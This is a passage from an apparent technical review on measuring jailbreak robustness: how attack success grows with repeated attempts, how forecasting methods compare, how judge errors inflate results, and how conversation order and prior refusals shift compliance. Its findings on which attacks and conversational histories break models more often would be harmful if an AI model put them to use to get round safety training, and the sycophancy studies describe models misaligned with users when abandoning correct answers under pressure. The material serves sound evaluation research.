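Across the 20 runs of each request at the four temperatures, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. Many of these flips were between a refusal and a hedged, partially compliant answer. When Larsen merged these two categories, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

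The flips at temperature 0 have two sources. One is rounding in the hardware, which can change the text of a reply. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text on all five runs for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The other source is the judge, a language model that ran with random sampling. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge still returned mixed verdicts on nine of them, so the judge alone caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The true number is probably higher, because this check works only when all five replies match.

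A flip rate is a poor guide to how easily a model breaks, partly because it depends on the number of runs. If there are only two verdicts, a request with failure probability *p* flips in *n* runs with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, the probability of a flip is 5% for five runs and 18% for 20. A higher flip rate can also accompany fewer failures. Flips were most common overall at temperature 1.0, where full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the replies at that temperature may have been less coherent, not safer.

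Larsen also measured how often one run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of five. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures show how reliably a single run gives the model's usual response, but an attacker needs the model to comply only once. If the model complies with a request on 20% of attempts, the majority verdict is "refusal", yet more than half of attackers who try the request four times will succeed.

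For combinations of request and model that produced full compliance at least once, Larsen estimates that an attacker would typically need just two attempts. That estimate covers 454 of the 3,504 combinations. The other 87% never produced full compliance in 20 runs, and those are the combinations whose breaking point a tester most needs to know.

### When the first failure comes

Suppose one request has a failure probability *p* on every attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. The first failure comes on attempt *k* if the model holds out *k* − 1 times and then fails, which has the probability

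P(first failure on attempt *k*) = (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) *p*.

Setting the chance of at least one failure in *N* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, equal to *q* gives the number of attempts needed to reach any chosen probability of failure:

*N*(*q*) = log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up.

With *p* = 1%, the median number of attempts to the first failure is 69, the 5th percentile is 6, and the 95th is 299. Two careful testers could therefore report breaking points of 6 and 299 for the same request on the same model, and neither result would be very unusual. The most likely attempt for the first failure is the first one, because a later first failure requires that the model not fail on any earlier attempt.

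Running each model once until it fails is also a weak basis for comparing models. If one model fails on 1% of attempts and another on 2%, the weaker model will last longer about a third of the time. The standard deviation of the number of attempts to the first failure is almost as large as the mean, so measuring the mean to within about 10% takes around 100 runs. For the model that fails on 1% of attempts, that is about 10,000 attempts at one request.

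The quantity is still well defined, because *p* fixes the median, the 5% point and every other quantile exactly. Similarly, a radioactive atom has a half-life even though nobody can predict when it will decay. A tester should estimate *p* from many attempts and report a quantile with its uncertainty, rather than the attempt on which one run failed.

The definition must specify what counts as an attempt. Many attacks make random changes to a request and can draw several replies to each version. Suppose one version in ten always works and the other nine never do. Trying ten random versions once each succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Trying one random version ten times succeeds only 10% of the time, even though both plans use ten attempts and any single attempt has a 10% chance of success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found in its tests that changing the number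 and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

### From one request to many

Benchmarks contain many requests, some much easier to break than others. If request *i* has a failure probability *p*ᵢ, the share of requests that break at least once in *N* attempts is, on average,

ASR@N = 1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*.

This curve rises more slowly than the curve for a single request with the average probability, because the easy requests tend to succeed early and almost all of those left are hard. Suppose half the requests succeed on 20% of attempts and the other half on 0.2%, for an average of 10.1%. After 20 attempts, 99% of the easy requests have succeeded at least once but only 4% of the hard ones, so the overall ASR is 51%. It would be 88% if every request succeeded on 10.1% of attempts.

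Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported that attack success across a benchmark approaches 100% as a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling because the chance of surviving *N* attempts at any one request falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in the same data that individual requests do follow exponential curves, and that the power law appears only in the average across requests.

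The hardest requests produce this pattern. After *N* attempts, most requests with a failure probability well above 1/*N* have broken and most of those well below it have not, so the unbroken share is close to the share of requests with a probability below 1/*N*. If the share below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, then the unbroken share is proportional to *N*^(−*b*), which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, showing that an exact power law in the average requires a power-law spread of very small probabilities.

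Their result also explains why Llama 3 8B, an exception in the 2024 data, broke faster than any power law would predict. It broke on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

It is less clear why real benchmarks should have this spread. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Benchmark designers may choose items with a range of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to write about a pattern as neat as a power law. If the first is right, the exponent partly reflects the choice of requests, which supports the view that a breaking point describes the test.

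### Forecasts from a Beta distribution

Testers can rarely afford thousands of attempts per request, so they want to forecast the curve from a short test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. It assumes that the failure probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

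*p*^(α−1) (1 − *p*)^(β−1).

Here α and β control the shape. A small α puts many requests close to zero, and the average failure probability is α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution gives an exact formula for the unbroken share:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The same quantity is a product of *N* simple fractions:

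β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *N* − 1)/(α + β + *N* − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that a request that has survived so far also survives the next attempt. The fractions move closer to 1 because the remaining requests are harder to break. For large *N*, the unbroken share is approximately a constant times *N*^(−α), so α is the exponent of the power law.

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4. The product then begins 4/4.4 × 5/5.4 × 6/6.4, and the average failure probability is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The table compares this mixed set of requests with one in which every request fails on 9.1% of attempts.

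| Attempts per request | ASR@N, mixed requests | ASR@N, identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 100% |

Half of the mixed requests break within about 18 attempts, and 90% within about 1,170. For the identical requests, 90% break within 25 attempts. From about 100 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks roughly 60% of the remaining mixed requests.

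Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found that testing one reply per request understates how often models fail, and that most of the increase from adding replies came within about three. They tested at most five replies per request, on small models and with simple rule-based judges. In the mixed example, the share of requests broken rises another 60 points between five and 1,000 attempts, even though the curve already seems to be flattening at five. Three attempts break 21% of requests and five break 29%.

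Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. They ran each combination 10,000 times per request to establish the true curve, then forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts from samples of 100. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed failure rate as its true rate.

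The simpler method does badly because it treats a request that never failed in 100 attempts as one that can never fail. A request with a true failure probability of 0.1% on each attempt has a 90% chance of not failing in 100 attempts, but it will probably fail at least once in 1,000. For a random-perturbation attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the true ASR at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. The simpler method forecast 77.2%, and SABER forecast 89.4%.

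Some of SABER's estimates were further off, including one that missed by six points for the same attack and model under the other judge. The estimates were more often too low than too high, which is dangerous for a developer because low estimates understate the risk. In tests of the Beta assumption, nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The tests used only 159 requests, so a pass does not rule out other distributions.

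### Two attacks that change places

The same framework explains why the better attack can depend on the number of attempts. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, a trained attack model succeeded more often than random perturbation, at rates of about 27% and 15% according to the fitted Beta distributions. By 15 attempts random perturbation had overtaken the trained attack model, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack.

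The fitted α was 0.16 for the trained attack and 0.37 for the random one. With the trained attack, failure probabilities cluster near zero and one. The attack works reliably on some requests and hardly ever on others, so further attempts add little. The random attack seldom works on any particular attempt but has some chance against most requests.

A developer who ranked these attacks by single-attempt success would therefore prepare for the wrong one if real attackers can automate their attempts. The ranking reverses because each attack succeeds more often over a different range of attempt counts, not because of sampling error.

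### Budget@τ as a breaking point

Feng and colleagues reduce the curve to a single number, Budget@τ, which is the number of attempts per request at which the ASR reaches a chosen level τ. In the mixed example, Budget@50% is about 18 and Budget@90% is about 1,170. Budget@τ resembles C@τ, but it counts attempts instead of computation and can be far larger than the number of attempts tested.

If a test of *n* attempts per request gives a success rate of ASR@n, the forecast is

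Budget@τ ≈ *n* [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

In three cases, the method used 200 attempts to forecast the number needed to reach 95%. It forecast 466, 382 and 197, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. The forecasts were off by 4% to 19%, which is good for a quantity that varies so widely between attacks.

Forecasts further ahead are more sensitive to α because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/α. In the mixed example, lowering α from 0.40 to 0.36 raises the forecast of Budget@90% from about 1,130 to 1,480, and that of Budget@99% from roughly 360,000 to 890,000. The formula also implies that a small α means a large budget, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

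With a fixed number of attempts, testers can often estimate α better by adding requests than by repeating the same ones. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate varied least with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has too few requests for that, so Feng and colleagues advise testing all of them and using the remaining attempts for repeats.

Budget@τ is a quantile over both the luck of each attempt and the choice of request. Budget@50% = 18 therefore means that a request drawn at random from the set has an even chance of breaking within 18 attempts, though a particular request may need two attempts or two million. Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of the chosen requests under a particular attack, model and judge, not as universal constants.

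### A model in which the exponent drifts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. The argument borrows from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps and escape when a random jolt carries them over a barrier. In this analogy, safety training puts a barrier between a request and a harmful reply. Each attempt randomly perturbs the request, which changes the height of the barrier, and the probability of a harmful reply is

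*p* = exp(−*A* − *H*/*T*),

capped at 1. *A* is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, *H* is a random barrier that depends on the perturbation, and *T* is the temperature.

Temperature affects only the second part. Suppose one perturbed request has *A* = 2 and makes the model fail on 1% of attempts at temperature 1. The formula gives a failure rate of 0.07% at temperature 0.5 and 2.4% at temperature 1.5, so the median number of attempts to the first failure is about 940 at temperature 0.5, 69 at 1 and 29 at 1.5. When Biroli used results at temperature 1 to predict results at four other temperatures, this formula had 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than one in which temperature scaled both barriers. Higher temperatures may not always raise the failure rate, since full compliance in Larsen's tests was lowest at the highest temperature.

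The number of attempts needed to produce a failure depends on the request's average failure probability over all perturbations. In Biroli's model, this average is approximately log-normally distributed across requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted median is about 1.2%, and roughly two thirds of requests lie between 0.2% and 7%.

A log-normal distribution has far fewer extremely small values than a Beta distribution, so very hard requests run out sooner and the curve has no fixed exponent. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose steadily from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. A tenfold increase in attempts would break about half of the remaining requests at an exponent of 0.33 and almost nine in ten at 0.89.

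A short test may not settle the question. To illustrate this, the table compares the Beta example with α = 0.4 and β = 4 to a log-normal distribution chosen to match it at 10 and 100 attempts. It gives the share of requests still unbroken under each distribution.

| Attempts per request | Beta | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 59% |
| 100 | 26% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 0.8% |

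A tester who stopped at 100 attempts could not tell these apart, yet they differ about fivefold at 10,000.

Biroli fitted each forecasting model to results from 100 perturbations of each of 400 requests, then compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000. The next table gives the typical factor by which each forecast of the unbroken share was wrong, where 1.0 is perfect. Granite and HarmBench are judge models, and Granite counts many more replies as harmful.

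| Model and judge | Trap model | Beta (SABER) | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both agree | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both agree | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The trap model did best in every row. Under the stricter labels, it also did better than the Beta model when Biroli fitted both to half of the requests and predicted the other half, so its extra parameters do not explain its success.

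These results don't contradict SABER's small errors at 1,000 attempts. An error of two percentage points in the ASR is minor when 20% of requests remain unbroken but large when 2% do. On Qwen2.5-3B under Granite, the Beta and log-normal distributions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The Beta distribution is good enough for most purposes when forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000, but the evidence favours the log-normal for forecasts to 10,000.

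That evidence comes from two small models released in 2024. The main attack also added noise inside the language model, which outsiders cannot do to a commercial service, although the statistical model's general form also held for random changes to the text. To make the forecasts, Biroli drew 300 replies to each of the 100 perturbations, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as in the run being forecast. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that testers can learn that shape from a small number of replies.

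### The last request in the benchmark

Other researchers had reported in 2026 that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli argues that this comes from the finite number of requests. With 400 requests, the unbroken share is an average of 400 exponentials. Once all the others have almost certainly broken, only the hardest one matters, and the curve becomes

unbroken share ≈ (1 − *p*)^*N* / 400,

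where *p* is the failure probability of that request. Random subsets of the benchmark support this. Each followed the general curve until its own hardest request took over, which happened later in larger subsets. A tester who extrapolates from this part of the curve is forecasting the behaviour of one request, and a larger benchmark would give a different answer. The same effect may explain why Llama 3 8B broke faster than a power law in the 2024 data.

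For Qwen2.5-3B under the Granite judge, the hardest request began to dominate at only about 100 attempts. Biroli then checked a sample of replies by hand and found that, on the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Nearly all the apparent breaks were errors by Granite, which wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the replies to these requests.

A judge's false-alarm rate of 1.4% hardly affects a test with one attempt per request, but with enough attempts the result reflects the judge's errors more than the model's resistance. If a request can never produce a harmful reply and the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of replies, the model still appears to break within *N* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. At *f* = 1.4%, this is 51% after 50 attempts and 99% after 300.

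*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that repeating unchanged requests produced an ASR of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the replies, and an estimated 42% in an informal manual review. Testers can limit this overcounting with fairly little work by having a person read the first flagged reply to each request and continuing the test if it is a false alarm. They don't need to read the thousands of unflagged replies unless they suspect that the judge is also missing failures.

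### A request that never broke in testing

If a model refuses a request in all 100 attempts, the result is censored. With no assumption about other requests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the model's probability of failing per attempt at about 3%, so an attacker with 1,000 attempts might be almost certain to succeed or have no chance at all.

Results from similar requests narrow this range, but how much depends on the assumed distribution. In the Beta example, a request that has survived *n* attempts breaks on the next with probability α/(α + β + *n*). This probability falls from 9.1% at the start to 0.38% after 100 attempts. The request still has a 60% chance of breaking by attempt 1,000 and an 84% chance by attempt 10,000. Under the log-normal distribution that matches the same short test, those chances are about 75% and 97%. Surviving 100 attempts is therefore less reassuring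 if Biroli is right, because the request is less likely to be one of the extremely hard ones.

Both distributions imply that every request breaks eventually. Some requests may be unbreakable by a given attack, for example because a filter blocks every harmful reply. Feng and colleagues allow for this by giving a share π of requests a failure probability of exactly zero. The ASR then levels off at 1 − π, and Budget@τ is infinite for any τ above 1 − π.

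Repeated testing identifies unbreakable requests very slowly. If 10% of requests are unbreakable and the rest follow the Beta example, a request that has survived 100 attempts has a 30% chance of being unbreakable. After 1,000 attempts the chance is 51%, and after 10,000 it is 72%. Repeated attempts alone will not establish that a request cannot succeed, so a developer who claims this needs a reason based on the system's design, such as a separately tested filter.

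Leaving unbroken requests out of the analysis is worse than any of these assumptions. Biroli keeps them as censored results, which show that a request is hard but not how hard. When Biroli instead fitted each request separately and dropped those with too few failures, the typical failure probability of Llama 3.1 8B appeared to be about 13% rather than 6%. Schaeffer and colleagues use a related method. They don't know the exact failure probability of requests that never failed, but they can count them, so they fit a distribution that puts the same share of requests below the smallest failure probability the test can measure.

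Even these methods sometimes cannot distinguish the models. In a second experiment on 200 requests, up to 135 never broke in 1,950 attempts under the strictest labels. The unbroken share hardly changed, so the Beta model, the power law and the trap model all forecast it almost perfectly.

### Rare failures across many different requests

A developer may be more concerned about 100,000 different requests sent once each than about one request repeated 10,000 times. In that case the danger comes from the most effective requests, at the opposite end of the distribution from those that need the most attempts to succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast how effective these requests will be from a test that produced no failures.

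The method starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that has never produced the behaviour can still have a measurable probability, such as one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

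For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous request in 10,000 would then have a failure probability of 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 2%.

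Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the probability that the most dangerous of up to 90,000 requests would succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline fitted to all the scores.

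That baseline's failure is not evidence against Biroli's model, because the baseline assumes that the negative logarithm of the probability is log-normal, whereas Biroli's model assumes it is normal. The two studies also extrapolate in opposite directions, one towards the requests most likely to cause a failure and the other towards those least likely to.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, read directly from the model. A smaller test used sampled replies, which is closer to what an outsider could do, and required at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. Its forecasts of whether the worst request's failure probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

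Many small risks can also add up, even if no single request has a low breaking point. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Yet repeating any one of those requests 100 times would almost certainly produce no failures.

All these forecasts assume that later attempts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This is reasonable for an attacker who perturbs a request at random or sends many variants at once. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that revise each attempt based on the last, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their requests in response to the model.

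## Order and conversation history

A tester who sends the same request in many fresh conversations can estimate a stable failure probability. Within a conversation, the chance that the next message breaks the model may depend on the messages before it. In that case, "this model breaks at pressure level 6" is incomplete unless the tester also reports how the conversation reached level 6.

The order of messages within a conversation can affect the result because every earlier message stays in the model's input. If each test item runs in a separate conversation and the tester switches off any feature that carries memories between conversations, the order of the items can't affect the result. An attacker can still remember earlier conversations and use a refusal in one to write a better message in the next.

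### One dose, many transcripts

Write *h* for the history, including the model's own earlier replies, and *p*(*h*, *d*) for the chance that a message of dose *d* breaks the model after that history. The failure probability that a tester measures at dose *d* is

P(failure at *d*) = Σ *w*(*h*) *p*(*h*, *d*),

where the sum covers every history the test can produce and *w*(*h*) is the share of conversations reaching dose *d* that have that history. These shares depend on the design of the test as well as on the model. In PropensityBench, for example, every agent that reached level 6 had already held out through all the lower levels. The shares stop mattering only if *p*(*h*, *d*) is the same for every history. A hiker's altitude depends only on where she is standing, but her tiredness depends on the route she took. A breaking point that needs no history would have to behave like altitude.

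Testers can sometimes solve the problem by choosing a better dose. If a model responds to the total pressure so far, and not just to the latest message, they can use that total as the dose. This fails if the order of the messages also matters, because two conversations with the same total can then have different results. Only the complete transcript is certain to work as the dose, but transcripts don't form a scale from lower to higher pressure.

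*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes the pressure on AI agents as cumulative and dependent on the agent's trajectory. Two agents using the same model can face different pressure because one has used more of its budget or has fewer permitted options left. In a travel-planning task, agents met fewer of the stated constraints when the researchers extended the task beyond 50 steps, even though no user pushed them to break a rule. A tester who measured pressure only by the strength of the user's messages would have recorded zero for both the original and extended tasks.

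### Two clean tests

One way to detect path dependence is to reorder every message except the last, which is the one the judge scores. If the failure rate changes, it depends on the order of the earlier messages.

Another test for order effects is to reach the same pressure level from below and from above. Physicists call a difference between the two directions hysteresis. Suppose a model fails in 20% of runs when the pressure rises from level 5 to level 6, and in 60% when it falls from level 7 to level 6. Level 6 is then below the 50% failure threshold when pressure is rising and above it when pressure is falling, so the model has no single threshold.

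No published study seems to have run either test in full on refusals of harmful requests, but several come close.

### The same content in a different order

In *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), attacks on small open-weight models succeeded more often when message severity rose steadily than when the same mix of severity levels came in random order over the same number of turns. This is the most direct evidence that order affects safety behaviour. The evidence is limited because the researchers matched the severity levels but not the exact messages, and because the models date from 2024 or earlier.

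In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens or passages of fiction, either before or after the task description. Random padding made GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast worse at the harmful tasks at shorter lengths when it came after the description than when it came before. Since the content was the same, its position made the difference. However, the effect mostly reflected a loss of competence, since the models also got worse at harmless tasks as the padding grew.

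The amount of history also changed refusal rates, in opposite directions for two models. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, although the results section describes only a halving. At that length Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so refusing less did not make it more useful to a criminal. A tester comparing the two models would get very different results on short prompts than at the end of a long job.

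The clearest reordering experiment, in *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 290 ordinary writing, planning and coding tasks in which one message made an ambiguous request and another clarified it. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%. The conversations contained equivalent information by the end, but the models tended to keep parts of their first interpretation after the user had corrected it. The researchers caution that order effects can overlap with a model's tendency to give recent text more weight. A gap of 7 to 10 points would matter when comparing two similar models, but it would not make a robust model weak.

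### The same request after a refusal

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports the closest thing to a hysteresis test on refusals. The title refers to a finding in social psychology that people are more likely to grant a small request after turning down a larger one. Jordan sent nine commercial models 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. Each request was sent in fresh conversations, on its own, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, or after a larger version of the request, which the model usually refused. The wording of the final request never changed. A response counted as compliance only if two judge models from other developers agreed.

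The table shows how often each model complied, as a percentage of 600 conversations per condition.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
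| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

Claude Opus 5's compliance rate for the same request was well below the 50% threshold when the request was made directly and well above it after the larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at a similar rate to Opus 5 when asked directly, but almost never after either kind of history. Having a history therefore strongly affected Gemini's compliance, but which history it had made hardly any difference.

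Asking a harmless question before the request lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. A tester who opens every conversation with small talk for realism therefore measures a different quantity from one who starts with the request.

Jordan also tried making a larger request on an unrelated topic first. This raised compliance for Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but significantly lowered it for five other models. Every model complied more after the related request than after the unrelated one, which suggests that the retreat to a smaller request has an effect of its own. The models differed mainly in how having just refused a request affected their compliance.

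These requests are much milder than requests for help with a crime, and complying with them is not clearly a failure. Jordan also used refused requests from public benchmarks, and most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. In that test, no model became significantly more compliant after a larger request, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the type of request as well as the model.

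To complete the hysteresis loop, a tester would also need to approach the request from below, by first asking for a smaller version that the model accepts. Jordan cites a 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues that did something similar with GPT-5 mini. A scripted history of earlier compliance raised the share of objectionable requests that the model did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's test, approaching from above raised the same model's compliance by only 5.2 points, which was not a statistically significant increase. The contrast looks like hysteresis but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different requests.

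### After the pressure stops

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured hysteresis directly, though on sycophancy and not on refusal. A user argues for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with growing insistence, then asks the model to ignore all that and answer from the facts. The hysteresis gap is

Δ = *p*(wrong answer after the reset) − *p*(wrong answer in a clean conversation).

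The gap would be zero if the model returned to where it started. Across seven open-weight models and two sets of 500 questions, the gap averaged 0.303. A neutral history of similar length left a gap of −0.007, so the length of the conversation was not the cause.

The average covers very different cases. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% in a clean conversation, 93% under pressure and 73% after the reset. On the other set, the probabilities for Qwen2.5-14B were 8%, 93% and 11%. Two models can therefore be equally swayed by pressure but recover very differently, and a breaking point measured only as pressure increases does not show this difference.

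Only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set met a strict standard for recovery after the user retracted the claim, a system message warned about it, or the model checked its own answer. Deleting the conversation history restored all 14. In five combinations with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the pressure messages gradually. Removing the strongest message reduced the average gap from 0.462 to 0.408, and removing the medium ones as well reduced it to 0.278. The gap reached zero only after every pressure message was removed.

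This is good evidence that the pressure in the latest message is the wrong measure of dose for these models, all of which date from 2023 or 2024. Total pressure over the conversation might still be the right measure, because the false claims stayed in the transcript. To rule that out, a tester would have to compare conversations that present the same messages in rising and falling order of pressure, which Shnaidman did not do.

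### Replies that influence later replies

Shnaidman's transcripts also contained the models' answers under pressure, which may have held the models back in addition to the user's insistence. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of a model's own words, using 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the transcript as the model's answer to the first question, then measured how the log-odds of "Yes" changed on the other question. The two transcripts differed only in that one token, so nothing else could have caused the change.

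Two runs with identical user messages can diverge at the first reply because the model draws its words at random. An early word can then alter the odds for the rest of the conversation. For example, a shift of 1 on the log-odds scale raises a probability of 50% to 73% and one of 5% to 12%. Later results in the two runs differ partly because of the first reply and partly because of new random draws.

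Armstrong could predict much of the pattern from the models' internal activations, but not always its direction. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the response of the parts of the network that process the earlier answer. The questions were about opinion or general knowledge, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how strongly it affects refusals. Survey researchers have studied similar effects in people for decades, and *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) applies one of their tests to language models.

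For refusals, the main evidence is *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns for each of three open-weight models and six datasets, and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. They then treated the conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Their measure of carryover is

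T = P(refuse | refused last time) + P(comply | complied last time).

T is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference and 2 if the model never changes its behaviour. On requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, T was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57, and on a second refusal dataset it was 1.59. T was lower for sycophancy (1.14 and 1.33) and factual errors (1.12 and 1.13).

T − 1 is the difference the previous reply makes to the probability of refusal. On SORRY-Bench, a model refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% after complying, a difference of 57 points. If the chain described the model exactly, the difference would shrink to 0.57², or 32 points, after two turns and to 0.57³, or 19 points, after three. Simhi and colleagues found that replies from two and three turns back had some additional influence, so the real effect may last longer.

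Much of this difference probably comes from the similarity of neighboring questions rather than from carryover. The researchers grouped similar questions to make the conversations coherent, and a model that refuses one request about weapons will tend to refuse the next one too, even if it has no memory of the first. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the topics, but that would happen under either explanation.

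A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B held the question fixed and compared histories that ended in a refusal with histories that did not. A previous refusal raised the chance of another by about 17 points on SORRY-Bench and 5 points on the other refusal dataset. The corresponding increases for sycophancy were 20 and 13 points. The experiment covered one model and only questions that it sometimes refused, so it does not show how large the effect is in general. It does suggest that a refusal makes another more likely, but by much less than 57 points, and it gives no reason to think that refusals carry over more than sycophancy does.

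An initial refusal also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the conversation will be safe. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), conversations in which the user clarified their intentions ended with similar harmfulness scores, between 3.0 and 3.3, whether or not the model had refused at the start. In a regression from the same study, however, safer first replies predicted safer conversations overall. Both results can be true if the first reply matters early on and later messages gradually outweigh it.

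### When a conversation changes which pressure works best

Conversation history can also change the order of the doses. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images and pushed them towards a wrong answer with five kinds of pressure, including claims of authority and claims that most people agreed. The pressure came with the question in the single-turn test and after the model had answered in the multi-turn test.

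Across all the models, authority worked better than social pressure in the single-turn test but worse in the multi-turn test. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.0035 and *p* = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷). A ladder that puts authority above social pressure would therefore be correctly ordered only for the single-turn test.

The reversal is less general than the averages suggest. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the wrong one.

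| Model | Authority, single-turn | Social, single-turn | Authority, multi-turn | Social, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51 | 39 | 47 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 38 | 43 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 15 | 26 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 65 | 69 | 57 | 67 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 39 | 39 | 1 | 14 |

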